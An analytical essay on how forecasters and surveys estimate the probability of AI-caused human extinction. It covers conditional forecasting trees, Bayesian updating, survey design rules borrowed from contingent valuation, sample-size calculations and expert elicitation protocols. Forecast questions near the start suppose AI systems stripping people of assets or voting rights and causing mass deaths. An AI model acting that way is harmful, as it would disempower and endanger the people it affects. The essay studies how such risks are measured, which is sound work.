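No one can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but forecasters can say in advance which earlier events would change it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a branch for each outcome and a revised probability at the end of each branch.

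The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen. A question scored highly if the event was reasonably likely and the change was large. A sure sign of extinction is of little use for learning about the risk by 2030 if it almost certainly won't appear by then.

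One high-scoring question asks whether AI systems will take basic powers away from many people in some country by 2030. Freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year would count, and so would preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts' average probability of extinction was 17%. Suppose that an expert who holds this view thinks such an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030 in a world headed for extinction by AI, and a 5% chance in a world that isn't. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives

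P(extinction | event) = (0.17 × 0.20) / (0.17 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.05) ≈ 45%

If it doesn't happen, the rule gives

P(extinction | no event) = (0.17 × 0.80) / (0.17 × 0.80 + 0.83 × 0.95) ≈ 15%

The event would more than double her estimate, but a quiet period until 2030 would lower it by only about two percentage points, because she expected one in either kind of world.

A superforecaster who starts from the XPT median of 0.38% and accepts the same 20% and 5% would move to about 1.5% after the event. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the expert's estimate is still about thirty times the superforecaster's. Several such events, each providing new information, would be needed to bring the two estimates close together.

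McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the AI questions that had the most users on two forecasting platforms. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, by the superforecasters' own estimates. But their best question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored only 6.34% of the maximum, and the best platform question scored 0.28%. These figures are rough because there were eight forecasters. The experts were also all highly concerned about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion.

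A more basic limit of the method is that the 20% and the 5% in the calculation are judgements too. Nobody has observed many worlds heading toward extinction and counted how often the warning came first. If the expert's 5% should have been 20%, the event would be no evidence of extinction, and she should stay at 17%. A conditional tree can show whether forecasters change their forecasts as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as answers start to arrive in 2030. An expert who said that the loss of voting rights would take her from 17% to 45%, but stayed at 17% after it happened, would have to explain why.

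## Which survey reforms could AI surveys adopt, and at what cost?

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against the event, so readers have to judge it partly by how carefully the organisers ran the survey. Economists who valued remote coasts had a similar problem and wrote rules for good surveys. The NOAA panel published the best-known set in 1993. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) makes 23 recommendations for the wider family of surveys that includes contingent valuation. The team of twelve includes Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, and Michael Hanemann, who worked on the Exxon Valdez survey, but none of the method's leading critics.

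Most of the main rules suit surveys of AI researchers, though some need changing and three don't carry over:

| Rule | For AI surveys | Reason | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of a defined population | Adopt with changes | Measuring a field's opinion requires one, but forecasting may not | ESPAI invites every author it can reach at six venues; LEAP uses a chosen panel |
| Interviews in person | Drop | Thousands of interviews would cost a lot and gain little | Neither |
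| Pretests | Adopt | Misreadings are cheap to fix before the survey starts | ESPAI |
| Conservative design | Drop | A probability that is too low is as wrong as one that is too high | Neither |
| Yes-or-no vote | Drop | Votes encourage honesty only if people may have to pay | Neither |
| Reminders of substitutes and budgets | Adopt with changes | Forecasters forget base rates and other outcomes, not other expenses | ESPAI in part, by listing five outcomes |
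| "No answer" option | Adopt | Without one, a blind guess looks like a judgement | ESPAI lets people skip questions |
| Follow-up questions on reasons | Adopt | Two people can mean different things by 5% | ESPAI for a random subset; LEAP |
| Scope tests | Adopt | A part can't be more likely than the whole | ESPAI between groups; LEAP within persons |
| Surveys at several dates | Adopt with changes | A trend may show that people are learning | Both |

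### Making sure people understand

Arrow and colleagues warned that many people answer survey questions without apparent difficulty even when they don't understand them well. Johnston and colleagues suggest at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, individual interviews on difficult points, and a trial run on a small sample where possible. They also want researchers to record what they learned from these tests and what they changed as a result.

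AI Impacts already tests its questions on people who talk aloud as they answer. It also asks a random subset of respondents some open questions. Some of them wrote about outcomes other than literal extinction, so AI Impacts warns that it isn't clear how much of the reported probability refers to everyone dying. Asking all respondents which outcome they mainly had in mind would take each of them a few seconds.

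A visible "no answer" option would cost more. According to Arrow and colleagues, nearly a quarter of Americans choose "don't know" on most attitude questions when a survey offers it, but pick an answer when it doesn't. ESPAI respondents answered, on average, 96% of the questions they saw, and some may have answered without having an opinion. If a quarter of respondents took the option, organisers who needed 2,450 answers would have to recruit about 3,270 people.

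Johnston and colleagues think a survey need not always include a no-opinion option, because it also lets people avoid the effort of deciding. AI Impacts could offer it to a random half of its respondents. If the answers given in that half were similar to those in the other half, people without an opinion would not be distorting the result.

### Recruiting and interviewing

ESPAI would probably fail the panel's test for participation. Arrow and colleagues thought that even very good surveys would lose at least 20% of their sample, but the 2023 ESPAI lost about 85%.

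Johnston and colleagues are less strict about response rates, because later research found only a weak link between them and bias, and efforts to raise the rate can make the bias worse. They suggest comparing people who respond early with people who respond after more contact. AI Impacts is well placed to do this. In 2022, 8–9% of researchers responded to its invitations before repeated reminders, which typically raise the figure to about 17%, so around half of its respondents did not answer the first email. If these late respondents gave lower probabilities than the early ones, people who never responded might give even lower probabilities.

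The panel preferred in-person interviews because interviewers can show pictures and keep people's attention. It disliked postal surveys, partly because people can read the questions before deciding whether to take part. But few economists followed this advice, and a review of 17 studies that compared internet surveys with other methods found only minor differences in the estimated values. An interviewer can also make people reluctant to give an embarrassing answer. The panel suggested testing for this by letting some people put a written vote in a sealed box.

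Short interviews with a small number of AI researchers would be useful, even though researchers don't need an interviewer to explain what AI is, because the interviewer can ask how they arrived at an estimate such as 5%. Sixty interviews would give a 95% chance of including at least one person who reasons in a way that only one researcher in twenty does. Sixty is too few to measure precisely how common each way of reasoning is. If half of the sixty gave the same reason, the true share among researchers could easily be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

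### Reminders when there is no budget

Contingent valuation surveys can remind households of their limited budgets. Estimating a probability doesn't use up money, but the probabilities of all possible futures must add up to 100%, and a researcher who has just read about extinction may give little thought to the other outcomes. A reminder for AI researchers could therefore describe several other ways that advanced AI might turn out. It could also give base rates, the known frequencies of comparable events.

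Arrow and colleagues saw that a reminder can itself distort answers. People overspend on the coast if it lists too few other uses for their money, and spread the money over projects nobody is offering if it lists too many. They wanted a reminder that was "more than perfunctory, but less than overwhelming", but did not know how long the list should be.

The problem is worse for reminders about base rates. A list of rare events may have helped shrink the college graduates' estimates of extinction, and a list of coin tosses and failed start-ups might have had the opposite effect. No list is neutral, because choosing which events are comparable to an AI catastrophe is most of the forecasting problem. Organisers could avoid imposing their choice by asking for a probability, then showing the reminder and letting people revise their answer. Publishing both numbers would show readers how much the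 reminder changed the answers.

Arrow and colleagues also made a more radical proposal, that the government produce standard valuations of a few oil spills, from small to large. Later surveys would ask only whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent one of these. Market researchers had found that surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand.

An AI survey could similarly ask whether extinction by AI this century is more or less likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full pack (about 2%). A researcher who says "less" could then compare it with drawing two particular cards in a row (about 1 in 2,700). This avoids asking for a tiny number, but the starting comparison may anchor answers, so organisers should randomise it.

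### No cautious direction

The panel preferred low estimates because it expected people to overstate what they would pay, but nobody knows whether AI researchers' estimates are too high or too low. A regulator may permit something dangerous if the estimate it relies on is too low, or block something useful if the estimate is too high. "Conservative" could also be misread, because it means a low figure to an economist assessing damages and a high one to a safety engineer estimating a risk.

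Organisers still have to choose whether to report the mean or the median and what to do with blank answers. For the similar problem of households that don't respond, Johnston and colleagues recommend calculating the total under several assumptions and publishing every result. They also mention a proposal that researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. AI Impacts could combine the two by naming its headline figure in advance and publishing the alternatives beside it. It could also borrow the panel's idea of approval by both sides by asking a critic such as Thomas Dietterich to agree to the wording.

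The panel wanted surveys to wait until some time after an oil spill, and to average the answers of separate samples taken at different times. A clear trend in the answers would count against the survey. That rule needs changing for AI surveys, because researchers ought to change their forecasts when the technology changes. The 2023 ESPAI collected all its answers in 20 days, so its results can't show whether a change in forecasts was lasting or a reaction to that month's news. Inviting a random fifth of the researchers each month for five months would help to show this at little extra cost. If answers jumped after a headline and then fell back, the jump was probably a temporary reaction.

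### Did the rules improve contingent valuation?

A rise in the share of surveys that pass scope tests would be some evidence that the rules worked. Johnston and colleagues consider it largely established that contingent valuation surveys can detect differences in scope. Two large surveys published in 1994, which used in-person interviews and extensive visual aids, found strong evidence that people respond to scope. But one of them, about mining near Kakadu National Park in Australia, interviewed people in 1990, before the panel existed. Its success suggests that careful surveys do better, but it isn't evidence that the panel's rules made surveys more careful.

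Even a higher pass rate after 1993 would be hard to interpret. It might reflect only larger samples, and Desvousges and colleagues found that most published tests can't show whether the response is large enough.

The rules were expensive to follow. Arrow and colleagues expected the cost of long personal interviews to limit the method to relatively major spills, although telephone surveys could cut interviewing costs by a third to a half. But the method spread far beyond such cases. By 2011, researchers had produced at least 7,500 stated preference studies. If the panel's rule on interviews was never widely adopted, most of these studies can't have met its standard.

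Johnston and colleagues complain that reviewers still used the 1993 rules as their main criteria. The rules did not cover internet surveys or choice experiments, in which people choose between packages that differ in price and several other features. Johnston and colleagues argue that outdated rules can misdirect research. But they also credit the panel with prompting much of the research that made the rules outdated, so treating the rules as permanent may have done more damage than the rules themselves.

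They don't want their recommendations to become mandatory, and they say that no single test should decide whether a survey is valid. This is sensible when each test rests on debatable assumptions about what people want, but it doesn't answer Hausman's complaint, because a survey's defender can always find other evidence to outweigh a failed test. Some tests of AI surveys can be stricter because they rest on the rules of probability, which don't depend on what people want.

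ESPAI could also get stuck with flawed questions. AI Impacts repeats almost identical questions each year to measure changes in opinion, so rewording a bad one would make its results harder to compare with earlier years. AI Impacts could give a random half of respondents the old wording and the other half the new one. This would preserve the comparison, but the margin of error for each half would be about 40% wider than for the full sample.

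### How many researchers would a good test need?

The ESPAI result that most needs replicating is the apparent failure of the scope test. In that test, 47% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from AI advances, while 51% did so for the narrower question about control. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one.

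Suppose that the true gap is 4 percentage points. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. They also want a good chance, typically 80%, of getting a significant result when the gap is real. This chance is called the power of the test. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.47 × 0.53 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.04² ≈ 2,450

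where 1.96 comes from the one-in-twenty standard and 0.84 from the 80% power. Two groups would need 4,900 people, but only 2,778 took part in the whole of ESPAI in 2023. The two groups that year had 1,321 and 661 people, which gave the test a power of about 39%. Even if the gap was real, the survey was more likely than not to miss it.

A better survey could assign researchers at random to three groups:

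| Group | People | Asked first | Asked later | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,450 | AI advances | Inability to control AI | Percentage |
| B | 2,450 | Inability to control AI | AI advances | Percentage |
| C | 300 | AI advances | Inability to control AI | "1 in X" |

Comparing the first answers from A and B tests for scope, because neither group has yet seen the other question. Comparing the two groups' answers to the same question shows whether order matters. For example, if people give AI advances a higher probability after reading about loss of control, either the reading reminded them of a danger or their earlier number acted as an anchor.

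Group C tests the answer format, and it can be small because the format's effect may be large. With 300 people, the survey would have 80% power to detect a fall of about 8 percentage points in the share of people who answer 10% or more. Unlike the college graduates, group C would see no list of rare events, so any difference from group A would come from the format.

Paying 5,200 people $50 each would cost $260,000. If 15% of those invited took part, AI Impacts would have to contact almost 35,000 researchers, compared with around 20,000 in 2023. It would need to recruit from more conferences and journals, which would change the population it was describing.

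Spreading the experiment over two annual surveys would avoid most of this. Two rounds the size of the 2023 survey would include about 5,500 people. Opinion might shift between the rounds, but random assignment within each round would keep the groups comparable. The main drawback is that the version of the question about the next 100 years would have to wait.

### Asking the same person twice

Comparing two answers from one person takes far fewer people, because differences between optimists and pessimists cancel out. Suppose that 10% of researchers give the narrower event at least 10% and the broader one less than that, while 6% do the reverse. The gap is again 4 points, but the other 84% of people stay on the same side of the line and add no noise. About 780 people would be enough:

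n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.06) / 0.04² ≈ 780

The drawback of this saving is artificial consistency. Arrow and colleagues rejected scope tests that asked each person about several sizes of damage, because people would adjust their answers to fit one another. Passing such a test is weak evidence that people would have been consistent without help, but failing it is strong evidence of confusion, because they had the chance to notice the problem.

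Organisers can reduce the effect by leaving several weeks between the questions. They should also give some people the same question both times, to measure how much answers vary when the question stays the same. If 8% of these people moved from an answer below 10% to one of at least 10%, most of the apparent mistakes in the example would be ordinary variation. LEAP could do this more easily than ESPAI because it already returns to the same panel.

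Several other checks compare answers from the same person. Surveys can ask researchers for the chance of extinction in one wave and the chance of survival in the next, or ask them to estimate separate causes before giving a total. But tests of anchors and lists of examples need separate groups, because people may remember a number they have seen. Johnston and colleagues suggest that surveys with repeated questions also report results from each person's first answer alone. AI surveys could do the same, which would preserve a comparison between groups that earlier answers haven't affected.

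### Ten experts in a room

A large survey gives each person a few minutes per question. Structured elicitation takes the opposite approach and spends hours with a small group.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, begins with a summary of the evidence and training in probability. Each expert writes down a private judgement. A facilitator then shows the group all the judgements and leads a discussion of why they differ. Finally, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them.

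In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed, experts privately give their lowest plausible probability, their highest plausible probability and their best guess. They compare answers and discuss their reasons, then privately estimate again without having to agree. The organisers average the final estimates, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

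These methods need not take more of experts' time in total. At 15 minutes each, the 2,778 people who took ESPAI in 2023 spent about 695 hours on it, enough for eight panels of ten experts to meet for a full working day. Panel members could agree on what counts as disempowerment before anyone gave an estimate, and could challenge weak arguments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. A day of discussion could reveal the source of disagreement much better than a 15-minute questionnaire.

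A single panel's result depends heavily on who is in it. If 47% of researchers would give extinction at least a 10% chance, more than one in five random panels of ten would include three or fewer of them. Discussion can also produce agreement without accuracy, much as each group of students bidding over an unpleasant noise settled on its own price. Organisers should therefore run several panels with no contact between them. Similar numbers from separate panels of similar experts would be better evidence than agreement within one panel, though the panels could still share a mistake.

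IDEA seems better for questions about extinction. The forecasters in XPT argued for months and still disagreed widely, so a SHELF group with the same range of views might have to settle on a compromise that none of its members believed. SHELF may work better for narrower questions on which experts share more evidence, such as when AI will be able to replicate a published study.

Small panels could help to write surveys, though they can't replace them for finding out what the field as a whole believes or for testing the effect of wording on thousands of people. If one panel found within an hour that half its members didn't count loss of control as "caused by AI advances", AI Impacts could fix the question before paying 4,900 people to answer it.
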